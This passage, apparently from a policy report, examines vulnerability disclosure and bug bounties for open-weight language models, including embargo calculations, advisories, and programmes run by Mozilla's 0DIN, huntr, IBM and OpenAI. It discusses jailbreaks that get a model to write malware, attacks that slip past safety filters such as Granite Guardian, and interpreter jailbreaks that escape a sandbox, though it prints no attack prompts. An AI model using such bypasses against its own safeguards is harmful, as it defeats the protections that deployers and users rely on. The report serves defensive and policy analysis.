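| Everyone | 50% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Finder, developer and the largest operators | 40% | 4,800 | 1% | 48 |

With these numbers, telling everyone is worse than telling only the developer, even though it leaves far fewer copies exposed. Private notice is better if publication makes an attack on an exposed copy more than 1.8 times as likely (7,200 divided by 4,000).

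Publication becomes the better choice if attackers already know about the vulnerability. If the chance of attack is 4% even while the report is private, private notice leads to 288 expected attacks, compared with 200 for publication. This is why evidence of real attacks usually shortens an embargo. Project Zero's 90+30 policy allowed only seven days in such cases.

Private notice also works better than publication when operators have no useful defence. If a warning could raise *m* only from 10% to 15%, publication would leave 6,800 copies exposed and help attackers while protecting few more copies. A warning is much more useful for a loading flaw, because operators can stop opening files from strangers.

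Telling a few large operators in private gives the best result in the table, though somebody may leak the report. If it leaks at the start of the month, the chance of attack rises to 5% and the expected number of attacks to 240. On these figures, limited notice is still better than immediate publication unless the chance of a leak is above about 79%.

The calculation counts every copy equally, although one may serve a million customers and another a single hobbyist. It also assumes that whoever runs a copy wants to protect it. Someone who wants malware will not install a fix or a filter, and can use the student's phrase on a private copy for as long as it works. An embargo can delay when that person learns the phrase. Repairs and warnings mainly protect deployers whose own users might misuse the model.

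### Whom to tell before the public

Zorz describes a version of limited notice that OpenAI has proposed for critical flaws in widely used software. The maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then give affected organisations early notice, bring in government agencies, and tell more parties as the plans become firmer. After the patch is out, they publish guidance and help operators install it. How early an organisation is notified depends on whom it protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. The maintainers make the final decision.

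A model developer would struggle to list everyone to notify privately. Alibaba, for example, doesn't know who runs most copies of Qwen. Casper and colleagues describe tracking the spread and use of open-weight models as an unsolved problem. The developer could still contact the big cloud companies that offer the model and the makers of its most popular derivatives. Downloads are concentrated in a few repositories, so a short list might cover many users. It would leave out hobbyists, small companies and anyone who downloaded the model and then renamed it.

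A developer can also warn everyone without giving the details. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week, naming the vendor, product and deadline but not explaining how the flaw worked. Willis hoped this would lead downstream companies to prepare for the fix. A model developer could do the same in a discussion thread. This would be useful for a flaw in a loading script, because makers of derivatives would know that a correction was coming. Announcing that someone has reported a jailbreak would be much less useful, because people can already assume that about almost any model.

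Casper and colleagues also recommend research on staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access before publishing the weights. Outsiders can then report flaws while the developer still controls every copy. Someone who finds a jailbreak at that stage can keep it private while the developer works on a repair, much as under an ordinary embargo, and the developer can postpone the release if the repair isn't ready.

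### Identifiers and advisories for flaws in weights

Users need a way to find out whether a notice applies to their copy. For software, they can look up a CVE number and compare versions, but developers seldom offer anything comparable for learned behaviour. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves, but generally not for flaws on its own servers. It issues none for jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model behaviour.

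That division makes sense for ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change for everyone at once, but it makes less sense for gpt-oss. Once OpenAI has distributed those weights, only the people who hold copies can replace them or add a filter, so they need a notice for the same reason that users of OpenAI's software do.

In 2024, Sidhpurwala and colleagues pointed to an apparent lack of processes for managing the life of a public model and deciding who owns it. Software makers commonly announce when they will stop repairing an old version. Without such an announcement from a model developer, a deployer who hears nothing about a jailbreak can't tell whether a repair is coming or the team has abandoned the model.

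A developer can write a useful advisory without a CVE number. It would repeat the version, settings and success rate from the finder's report and describe the behaviour in general terms. It would also cover whether a newer version performs better and what deployers can do in the meantime. The GLM4 notices show why these details matter. That flaw had a CVE number, but users still couldn't tell which version was safe.

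Derivative models are the hardest to cover. The developer could list the popular ones and test the attack on them, but would miss most of the rest. Fine-tuning may remove the flaw or make it worse, and the name of a fine-tuned copy may not identify the original model. Unless the copy's maker recorded where the weights came from, a deployer who searches for advisories about it will find none.

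## How bug bounties work and where they cover open-weight models

Bug bounty programs often pay before anyone has repaired the flaw, so developers can pay people to find flaws in released weights even though those flaws are hard to repair. IBM and OpenAI have offered money for attacks on their own open-weight models, and two outside organisations pay for flaws in other companies' models or in the files that store those models.

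### From scope to payment

The student with the malware phrase could report it to the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), Mozilla's bug bounty program for flaws in other companies' generative AI. Its terms of 2 October 2026 cover both open-source and commercial models, provided they are widely used. A model flaw must lie in the model itself and affect the latest available generation. The latest-generation rule suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because thousands of people may keep running an old open-weight version after its flaws stop qualifying for a bounty.

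She can withhold the phrase at first. 0DIN recommends that finders start by sending an abstract that names the model and describes the flaw in general terms. Within three business days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it might pay for it.

Most bounties also have rules about testing. Meta, whose bounty mainly covers Facebook, WhatsApp and its other products, tells finders to use test accounts and not to touch other people's accounts without written consent. Piao and colleagues found rules of engagement in 73% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 39% of those that don't. Many such rules protect customers and running services. Someone who tests weights on her own laptop can't disturb other users, so an open-weight developer could keep its testing rules very short.

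Once the student submits the full details, 0DIN tries to confirm them within two weeks. Confirming a report can be hard with a hosted model. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a reported prompt doesn't work, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears about once in a hundred tries. With open weights, reviewers can at least compare their own success rate with the finder's.

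The next check is for duplicates, which bounty programs handle very differently. Meta normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it doesn't have to tell later finders anything about the earlier report. 0DIN splits the reward if two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days. For a low-severity flaw, it pays the first finder the full amount, the second half that amount and the third a fifth of it.

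The payment then depends largely on severity. 0DIN pays up to about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed a narrower range of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, the category that fits the student's phrase.

If she accepts the offer, she enters a contract with 0DIN, which agrees to pay her within 30 days. She can stay anonymous in the public notice but has to give 0DIN a government photo ID and a tax form. 0DIN can't pay people in countries under US sanctions. She would need only an account to post in a Hugging Face thread.

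The contract also restricts what she can publish. Finders must keep the details confidential while 0DIN checks them and, if they sign, until the agreed disclosure. 0DIN gives the makers of AI applications up to 120 days to fix a flaw once it has reached them. For a flaw in a model, it sets no deadline and publishes the details when it decides the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. If the phrase also works on newer models, publication could take years, and the student couldn't warn deployers herself in the meantime.

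### What software bounties bring in and what they cost

Research on ordinary software is fairly favourable to bounties. Piao and colleagues cite studies in which bounties increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often for less than companies would have spent on internal security work. In one of these studies, Walshe and Simpson found that a bounty programme costs less per year on average than two additional software engineers, but this comparison doesn't show how many serious flaws the engineers would have found.

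The reward is only part of the cost, because someone also has to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. If *R* is the reward, *c* the cost of reviewing one report and *v* the share of reports that are valid, the cost of each valid finding is:

R + c / v

In a hypothetical bug bounty program, a developer pays $500 for each valid report and spends $200 of staff time reviewing every report, valid or not. If one report in ten is valid, each valid finding costs $2,500, including $2,000 for review. If half are valid, the cost falls to $900. The quality of reports can therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

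For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025) first surveyed 51 open-source maintainers who had confirmed vulnerabilities through huntr. The maintainers listed what helped and what bothered them when reviewing reports, and the researchers sorted the answers into 40 items. In a second survey, they asked 90 maintainers, including some from projects with other bounty programmes, to rate the items on a five-point scale. They then interviewed 17 people from the first survey for an average of 53 minutes each.

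They didn't average the ratings, because the steps on such a scale may not be equal. Instead, they estimated a worth *π* for each item, so that the chance of a maintainer preferring item *j* to item *k* is:

πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

With made-up worths of 0.06 and 0.02, for example, maintainers would prefer the first item three times out of four.

Maintainers rated private disclosure and greater visibility for the project as the most important benefits. The worst problems were finders who cared more about money or CVE numbers than about improving the software, and the pressure to review reports, followed by reports without a working demonstration. Maintainers counted rewards for valid reports, such as points for the finder, among the platform's most helpful features, so they didn't object to incentives as such.

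The sample probably makes bounties look somewhat better than they are. Every maintainer in the first survey had confirmed at least one real vulnerability, so maintainers who had received only worthless reports couldn't take part.

Ayala and colleagues cite surveys and interviews by Akgul and others, which found that rewards and the chance to learn attract finders, while communication problems discourage them most. Maintainers ranked poor communication with finders as their smallest difficulty. Piao and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that finders also complain about slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback.

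huntr paid the rewards for these projects, while maintainers, who often had little funding, still had to review the reports. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model could end up in the same position if an outside organisation offered a bounty for flaws in it.

### Rewards for flaws in model files

huntr now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, which acquired it in July 2025. It pays for flaws in the formats that store models, so its rewards apply to open-weight models whether or not their developers take part. huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offered up to $3,000 in March 2026, or up to $1,500 for pickle files. huntr didn't explain the lower price. Perhaps it reflects how well known the danger of pickle files already is.

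The programme covers backdoors as well as files that run an attacker's code. huntr aims to review reports within 45 days, but it calls the programme a beta and doesn't promise a CVE number or a publication date. In its *Huntr 2.0 FAQ* of June 2026, huntr wrote that the programme would stay open for now and might later become a contest. The FAQ didn't repeat the prices, so they may have changed since March.

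Huntr's better-known bounty, for open-source AI software, took no new reports after 30 June 2026, and huntr planned not to publish or pay for any report it hadn't processed by 31 July. Pluto Security had reported the configuration flaw in Transformers through that programme in February. Someone who finds a similar flaw today can report it through GitHub's private form or ask to join Hugging Face's private bounty.

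Even while the programme was open, it excluded many flaws in loading code. Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025, staff would probably mark a report "informational" if it concerned a local library that could load pickle files, unless the maintainers asked for a full review. This may explain why so many reports about the conversion scripts in Transformers received similar labels.

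huntr has replaced the software bounty with timed contests. Finders attack AI agents on huntr's own systems, such as an imitation stock brokerage assistant, and their place on a leaderboard determines the prize. According to huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, software checks at once whether an attack has worked, which avoids long reports, slow triage and arguments about severity. It also relieves the maintainers of open-source projects, some of whom had had enough. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* announced that the foundation would no longer accept reports through the platform. A contest entry shows how to defeat huntr's agent, though, and the developer of the model inside it doesn't necessarily receive a report.

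### Mozilla's prices for open-weight models

0DIN comes closer to what the student needs because it pays for learned behaviour. In June 2026 its list of models in scope named several with open weights:

- BigScience's BLOOM
- Cohere's Command R
- IBM's Granite
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

The list did not name Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma or gpt-oss, but it ended with an entry for "Other Models", so it would make sense for someone with a Qwen jailbreak to send the abstract first. ABEJA's model might not meet the requirement that a model be commonly used, in which case a flaw in it would earn nothing here either.

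0DIN's highest reward for model flaws, $15,000, is for extracting the parameters of a closed model, so it can't apply to weights that anyone may download. 0DIN marks the category as not applicable to BLOOM but has no such note beside Llama 4 or Granite, though its terms rule them out too. The highest reward for open-weight models is therefore $5,000, for content manipulation, which means predictably inserting harmful or misleading material into what a model reads or writes. An interpreter jailbreak, in which the attacker uses a model's ability to run code to escape its sandbox, pays $2,500.

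Some jailbreaks earn no bounty because of their subject. For both Granite and Command R, 0DIN excludes jailbreaks that yield instructions about illegal drugs, and for Granite it also excludes those that yield copyrighted text. It does not exclude malware for either model, so the student's phrase could still qualify.

Mozilla can't retrain these models, but 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* lists other uses for the findings, as test probes, information for customers and signals for evaluating models. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a weekly public dataset of disclosed flaws. Most entries give only the type of flaw, the model, the finder and a summary of the risk. A small, vetted group of entries also includes the prompts, the model's responses and patterns for detecting the attack. Deployers can use the dataset to see which models have known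 problems, and can use the fuller entries to help build filters.

### Developers that pay for attacks on their own open weights

IBM, which publishes its Granite models on Hugging Face and GitHub, is the clearest case of an open-weight developer with its own bounty. In *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, it offered up to $100,000 in total for successful jailbreaks. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, invites the participants. IBM had renewed the programme with the same maximum by May 2026, according to its *Granite trust, safety and security*.

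To qualify for IBM's Granite bounty, a jailbreak has to work while Granite Guardian, a separate open-source model that screens for harmful content, is switched on. IBM reasons that companies should deploy the two together, so it has little use for an attack that Guardian already stops. By IBM's own measurement, only 0.03% of the attacks in HarmBench, a standard test, succeed against the pair, and the bounty lets people try less predictable ones. But anyone who downloads Granite can leave Guardian out, and a jailbreak that works only on the unprotected weights falls outside the programme's main aim.

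IBM plans to use successful attacks to generate training data for Granite. HackerOne describes this practice as a way to align future versions. Neither company's announcement gives the number of jailbreaks found, the average reward or a date for any fix.

In August 2025, OpenAI held a $500,000 contest to find vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two gpt-oss models. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and ten winners were to receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* that the prizes were for vulnerabilities nobody had identified before.

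More than 600 teams took part, according to Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, which sells software for overseeing AI systems. Divided among 600 teams, the $500,000 fund comes to about $833 each, close to what 0DIN pays for one jailbreak, although most teams would have received nothing. At 0DIN's prices, the fund would have bought between 500 and 1,000 jailbreaks. OpenAI instead got a small number of results that expert judges considered the best. The contest ended with a symposium where winners and honourable mentions presented their work, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

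This was a considerable change from 2023, when OpenAI kept model safety problems out of its bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's reason at the time, which was that these problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The flaws in gpt-oss-20b were no easier to fix. A contest avoids part of that problem because the organiser can reward what it learns from an attack without treating each attack as a bug that needs its own fix.

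The contest's weakness is its closing date. People will probably keep finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b for as long as they use it, but a team that found one in the fourth week was too late for a prize.

Meta's position on Llama is less clear, and a finder would have to ask whether a report qualifies. Meta's *Looking back at our Bug Bounty program in 2024* (2025) invited reports of privacy and security problems in its large language models, including ways to extract their training data. The current rules have nearly the same wording and don't mention Llama. The phrase "Meta's large language models" includes Llama if read literally, and an extraction attack may be easier to develop on weights the attacker can examine directly. Meta also listed "Open source" among its eligible technologies in May 2026, which might cover the code it publishes alongside a model.

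Meta's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it would not pay for an ordinary jailbreak of Llama. Mozilla, which had no part in making the model, could pay $500 to $1,000 for the same finding.

### What the larger bounties for hosted models buy

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Measured at the middle of each price range, rewards for flaws rated medium or above are now, on average, over four times what they were.

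OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Part of the payout comes from bonuses for a high-quality report and for the finder's record with the programme. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration of the bug because it isolates the problem and helps engineers fix it.

A company that hosts its model can then apply that fix for everyone. In December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia found that changing a number in a request to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, returned another user's prompts and answers. Meta deployed a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*. Meta controlled the service, so the report it paid for led to a definite repair about a month later.

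Bounties for harmful behaviour by a hosted model are usually smaller. OpenAI (2026) opened its separate safety bounty to the public on 25 March, and Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded findings in that programme and gave the recent average payment as $250, the minimum. The writer thought good safeguards were the most likely explanation, but couldn't rule out a lack of participants or overly strict judging, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

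Universal jailbreaks are the exception. According to the same post, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's questions about biological risks, in a program that ran for about three months. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new techniques that get detailed answers to a wide range of harmful questions. Both companies vet participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

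Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* targets its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters around its models. The nearest open-weight equivalent is IBM's bounty for attacks that get past Granite Guardian.

| Scheme | Who pays | Form | What earns money | Highest reward | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huntr model files | Palo Alto Networks | Standing bounty | Flaws in file formats | $3,000 (March 2026) | Yes |
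| 0DIN | Mozilla | Standing bounty | Jailbreaks and other flaws in models and AI applications | $15,000; $5,000 for flaws in open weights | Yes |
| Granite | IBM | Invitation only, fixed budget | Jailbreaks that get past Granite Guardian | $100,000 for all findings together | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21-day contest in 2025 | New flaws in the model | $50,000 per winning team | Yes |
| Meta Bug Bounty | Meta | Standing bounty | Security and privacy flaws, including training-data extraction | $300,000, for flaws in WhatsApp | Llama not named |
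| OpenAI security | OpenAI | Standing bounty | Vulnerabilities in its products | $172,000 with bonuses | Aimed at hosted products |
| OpenAI safety | OpenAI | Standing bounty | Abuse and safety risks in its products | $7,500 | Aimed at hosted products |
| Anthropic model safety | Anthropic | Standing bounty, vetted finders | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | No |

### Whether a reward leads to a repair

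None of the terms that Mozilla, huntr, IBM and Meta publish requires developers to fix reported vulnerabilities. Meta promises to investigate and respond to valid reports, which is more than most model pages offer, but it doesn't promise a fix.

With 0DIN, the developer may not hear about the flaw. After signing a contract with the finder, 0DIN looks for a contact in the developer's security.txt file and then tries five likely email addresses, such as security@ and info@. If someone answers, the developer can choose to receive the full report. 0DIN doesn't mention posting in a model repository, so a developer like ABEJA, which names only its repository as a channel, could miss the message. The student might then be paid and bound to silence while the developer still didn't know about the phrase.

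huntr's finders face stricter limits. Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, they give Palo Alto Networks exclusive rights to their work and agree not to disclose it to any third party, though they may use it for non-commercial research and teaching. Palo Alto Networks may share the finding with whomever it likes. It bought huntr partly to strengthen its own AI security product, so its customers could get protection before the people who maintain an affected model or library find out.

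Of these schemes, huntr's old software programme came closest to paying for repairs, as it also rewarded maintainers who patched a confirmed vulnerability. That programme has closed, and the current terms exclude maintainers from prizes that concern their own software. huntr still rewards code that detects a flaw. Detection may be the best protection available for copies of a model that nobody will ever update, but Palo Alto Networks owns the detection code and can decide who gets it.

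## Why some developers of open-weight models pay no rewards

Developers that pay nothing for vulnerability reports have said very little about why. Most of the public evidence comes from the Hiroshima reporting framework. Its 2025 form combined evaluation metrics, report channels and incentive programmes in a single question, and several companies addressed incentives in one line.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that publishes its PLaMo-100B model on Hugging Face, wrote in April 2025: "We do not have such an incentive program." It gives no reason, but it names a contact point on its website for security and privacy issues, so someone who finds a vulnerability can presumably contact its staff privately. ABEJA gives no reason either and names no private route for reports. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms group that publishes model cards for its publicly available models, also gives no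 reason, but its security response team accepts vulnerability reports from outsiders.

AI21, an Israeli developer that has released an open-source model, comes closest to explaining why it pays no rewards. It wrote that it has no incentive programme but instead hires outside experts to evaluate and test its models. It doesn't say why it prefers this arrangement. Asked on the form whether a wide range of people could report vulnerabilities, AI21 answered that it publishes white papers. It doesn't describe a channel for uninvited reports.

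Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, releases language models to the open-source community and has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since 2023. It doesn't say whether the programme pays rewards. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, lets anyone report vulnerabilities through its inquiry form. It says it "currently" has no incentive programme but doesn't explain why. KDDI's subsidiary ELYZA builds language models, but KDDI doesn't say in these answers whether ELYZA publishes their weights.

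Some large American companies that release weights do pay for vulnerability reports. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI told the OECD about their bounties, although OpenAI answered four months before it released gpt-oss.

| Developer | Date of answer | Report channel | Rewards | Reason for not paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | November 2025 | Open discussion on the repository | None | None given |
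| Preferred Networks | April 2025 | Website contact for security and privacy issues | None | None given |
| SoftBank | April 2025 | Security response team | None | None given |
| AI21 | March 2025 | None described | None | None given, but hires outside testers instead |
| Rakuten | April 2025 | Vulnerability disclosure programme | Not stated | Not applicable |
| Google | April 2025 | Vulnerability reward programme | Bounty, running since 2010 | Not applicable |
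| Microsoft | April 2025 | Online portal for researchers | Bounties, extended to AI products | Not applicable |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Disclosure policy and model behaviour form | Bounty | Not applicable |

Some of these answers may be out of date. The OECD published newer reports from KDDI, Rakuten, Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2026. By late November it had listed no newer reports from the four developers in the table that said they had no incentive programme.

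In *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, the OECD hopes that companies' HAIP reports will give their peers concrete examples of how to manage AI, but the reports offer little to learn from about rewards. Outsiders can only guess why ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank don't pay them. The usual arguments against paying come from other companies, mainly OpenAI and Google, and from the experience of software projects.

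### Flaws that remain after the developer has paid

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its bug bounty in 2023, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. If a developer pays $1,000 for the student's malware phrase and trains the next version to refuse it, someone else can reword the phrase and ask for another $1,000. Developers of ordinary software can hope to run out of serious bugs, but there is no obvious end to the rewordings. An open-weight developer also can't install even the first fix on other people's copies of the model.

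This is a good argument against promising a fixed price for every jailbreak, but a much weaker one against paying at all, because a developer can use a jailbreak to build a filter, train the next model or warn deployers. OpenAI itself now pays for some such flaws through its separate safety bounty, which SecurityBrief describes as part of a wider change in how AI companies define product risk.

A developer can also limit what it spends on rewards by setting a fixed budget, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss contest and IBM did for its Granite bounty. It could pay only for methods that work across many kinds of request, and treat a reworded phrase as a duplicate. None of this applies to flaws in loading code, where a developer can usually correct the faulty line.

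Google objects instead that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features. A model that can write software can also write malicious software, and a developer may not be able to remove the second ability without damaging the first. Paying people to demonstrate this would teach the developer nothing new. According to SecurityWeek, Google wrote when it opened its AI bounty in October 2025 that a reward programme was not "the right format" for problems with content. Google did pay for other AI flaws, and by then had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products.

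The objection is persuasive for abilities but less so for refusals. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for malware, someone who gets past the refusal has shown that a particular protection fails. With open weights, anyone can also measure how often it fails, and the developer may not have known either fact.

Google can also direct reports about content to the feedback buttons in its products, but downloaded weights don't come with such buttons. An open-weight developer that copies Google's exclusion needs to give users another way to report content, though it could do that without paying for the reports.

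### Developers with no service to protect

A company that hosts its model has a direct reason to pay for vulnerability reports, because a flaw can expose its own customers and servers. A developer that only publishes weights has no customer accounts to protect. If a jailbreak embarrasses a bank that runs Alibaba's Qwen in its chatbot, the bank suffers most of the damage. Alibaba would pay the whole reward, while the bank and thousands of other deployers would get much of the benefit.

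This is probably the best economic argument against rewards for open weights, but it doesn't fit the companies that told the OECD they pay nothing. ABEJA hosts models for customers, Preferred Networks has launched PLaMo as a product, and AI21 has business customers, so all three have services and reputations to protect. However, a bounty for their services need not cover the weights they give away. The argument fits a volunteer such as reeducator much better.

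Even then, perhaps someone other than the developer should pay the rewards. Mozilla already pays some through 0DIN. Deployers that rely on the same model could also share the cost of a bounty, but each would prefer to let the others fund it and still read the resulting advisories.

### Free reports and small budgets

Developers already get some reports for free. Pliny the Liberator, evidently not motivated by the money, published jailbreaks of gpt-oss while OpenAI was offering prizes for new flaws. The developer of a famous model can expect many people to look for flaws without being paid.

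Nguyen and colleagues found that most unpaid reports in model repositories concern ordinary software problems. People often write these reports because something went wrong while they were using the model. Few will spend a week looking for a backdoor in a little-known model as a favour to its developer.

Small developers may lack the money to pay rewards. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues) lists the size of each organisation that reported in 2025. It classes ABEJA as medium-sized and Preferred Networks, AI21, SoftBank, KDDI and Rakuten as large. A shortage of money could therefore explain ABEJA's decision but is unlikely to explain SoftBank's. These categories are crude, though, because the OECD normally counts a company as large once it has 250 employees, and a large company can have a small AI team.

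Bounties cost less than the headline rewards suggest. Programmes on HackerOne paid an average of almost $42,000 each in the year to June 2025, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. The 100 largest programmes paid $51 million of the $81 million total. If the average and the total cover the same programmes, the rest paid an average of about $16,000 each.

According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the British security company advertised rewards of up to $80,000 in 2025 and paid $59,400 for a little over 50 reports, or about $1,100 each. Around 420 people took part, so most apparently earned nothing. By contrast, Salesforce told the OECD that it had invested more than $23 million in its bounty programme.

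Most companies could afford $16,000 a year, though a volunteer probably couldn't. Staff time may be harder to find. Somebody has to read the reports whether or not the developer pays for them, and in a small team the person best able to judge a jailbreak may also be training the next model.

### AI-written reports and curl's bounty

The prospect of many worthless reports is a more serious deterrent. The best-known example is curl, a free data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and had spent more than $100,000 by January 2026, when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that payments would stop at the end of the month.

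People had been using chatbots to write long, plausible reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. According to Stenberg, curl confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but less than 5% in 2025. A few maintainers had to read every report. Stenberg hoped that people would send fewer badly researched reports without a reward.

Other open-source bounties closed in the following months, including huntr's. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run by HackerOne for widely used open-source software, stopped taking new reports in March. Node.js, which depended on the fund, then stopped paying rewards. HackerOne said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source maintainers could repair them, which was nearly the opposite of curl's explanation.

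By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that the invented vulnerabilities had almost disappeared and that curl was receiving a growing number of good reports, nearly all of them written with the help of AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, described a similar change that spring.

Reports to curl improved soon after it stopped paying for them. The kernel project doesn't pay for reports itself, but its reports also improved, which suggests that better AI models were a large part of the cause. Two maintainers' accounts are limited evidence, and neither project deals with jailbreaks.

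HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* has broader figures, though they end in June 2025. Valid reports about AI rose by 210% in a year, while the number of programmes that covered AI or had received a valid AI report rose by 270%, to 1,121. Valid AI reports per programme therefore fell slightly, and the growth is weak evidence about whether individual reports got better. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339%, so the average reward per report rose by roughly 40%. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in showing that they are growing.

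A developer that ruled out rewards in 2025 because of junk reports now has less reason to refuse them, but it may instead receive too many correct reports. It can limit payment to the first finder, but when eleven people report the same flaw, as in Himanshu Anand's case, staff still have to identify the ten duplicates.

Jailbreaks could make this much worse. Someone could set an AI agent to attack a downloaded model overnight and submit hundreds of working prompts. The developer can run the same kind of agent on its own computers, so it shouldn't pay $1,000 for anything the agent would find in an hour. It would do better to pay only for what its automated tests miss, such as a backdoor or a failure that only a native speaker of Polish would notice.

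### What five more findings might cost

A hypothetical developer receives 20 reports a year without paying a bounty, and five are valid. With a bounty, it receives 200, and ten are valid. Each report costs $100 to check, and the bounty pays $1,000 for each valid finding, slightly below the $1,090 average that HackerOne reports. The 5% share of valid reports under the bounty is about as low as curl's in 2025.

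| | No reward | $1,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 200 |
| Valid findings | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of checking | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of rewards | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost per valid finding | $400 | $3,000 |

The bounty adds $28,000 in costs but only five of the ten findings, because the developer would have received the other five anyway. Each additional finding therefore costs $5,600, more than the $3,000 average. Of the $28,000, $18,000 is spent on checking the extra reports and $5,000 goes to people who would have reported their flaws for free.

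The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Cost per additional finding |
|---|---|
| None | $5,600 |
| The reward falls to $500, and people send the same reports | $4,600 |
| Checking costs $10 per report | $2,360 |
| 30 of the 200 reports are valid | $1,920 |
| Nobody would have reported anything without a reward | $3,000 |

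Developers save much more by reducing the cost of checking reports than by halving the reward, which saves little. Open weights make it easier to reduce that cost. A developer can run each reported prompt a hundred times automatically before anyone reads the report. This works for jailbreaks but not for a subtle backdoor, which may take an expert days to confirm.

Whether $5,600 is a good price for a finding depends on how much harm it prevents. If operators of only a quarter of an open-weight model's copies act on an advisory, and the harm is spread evenly across copies, the flaw must threaten more than $22,400 of total harm for the finding to be worth the price. A backdoor in a model that hospitals use could easily pass that threshold, but a jailbreak that produces rude jokes would not.

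### What a reward can buy

Searching for vulnerabilities is skilled work that companies pay for when they hire testers. A company of SoftBank's size would find it hard to argue that the same work is worth nothing when an outsider does it. People who make a living from bounties also have little reason to spend time on a model whose developer has announced that it doesn't pay.

A developer can also use rewards to keep reports private by making payment conditional on confidentiality. This gives the student a reason to wait before posting her phrase, though money does not persuade everyone, as Pliny showed. The developer first needs a private way to receive reports. If ABEJA offered $1,000 for jailbreaks posted in its repository's open discussions, it would be paying for phrases that anyone could already read.

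The threat that a finder will sell to criminals instead is probably weaker for jailbreaks of open weights than for software vulnerabilities. A criminal who wants a model that writes malware can often download a copy with the refusals already removed. A hidden flaw in the code that loads a model is more valuable to an attacker, because it can give them control of other people's computers.

Rewards may do the most good for models that few outsiders examine. People who want to become known for jailbreaks will attack famous models, and 0DIN pays only for flaws in commonly used models. A Japanese-language model such as PLaMo-100B may therefore get little attention from people seeking fame or 0DIN's rewards. Salesforce directed attention to its XGen text models by holding a hackathon in which teams competed to find vulnerabilities. In the cost example, a bounty is also better value when nobody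 would have reported anything without it, because each additional finding then costs $3,000.

Many models get little attention because hardly anyone uses them, and a bounty for those would waste money. Bounties make more sense for models that few people study but that someone uses where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Credit, grants and commissioned testing

Developers can encourage reports without paying for each one. The cheapest way is to give finders public credit. Microsoft pays bounties, but it also thanks finders at its BlueHat conference and through a recognition programme. Even a small developer could name the finder in an advisory, which would help a student who wants a job in security. But credit can attract poor reports too. Maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues complained that some finders mainly want CVE numbers.

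A grant helps people who have the skill to test a model but can't afford to run it. PLaMo-100B has about 100 billion parameters, so its weights take up around 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, far more than an ordinary laptop can load. A grant of time on rented machines would let the student test the original model instead of a compressed copy.

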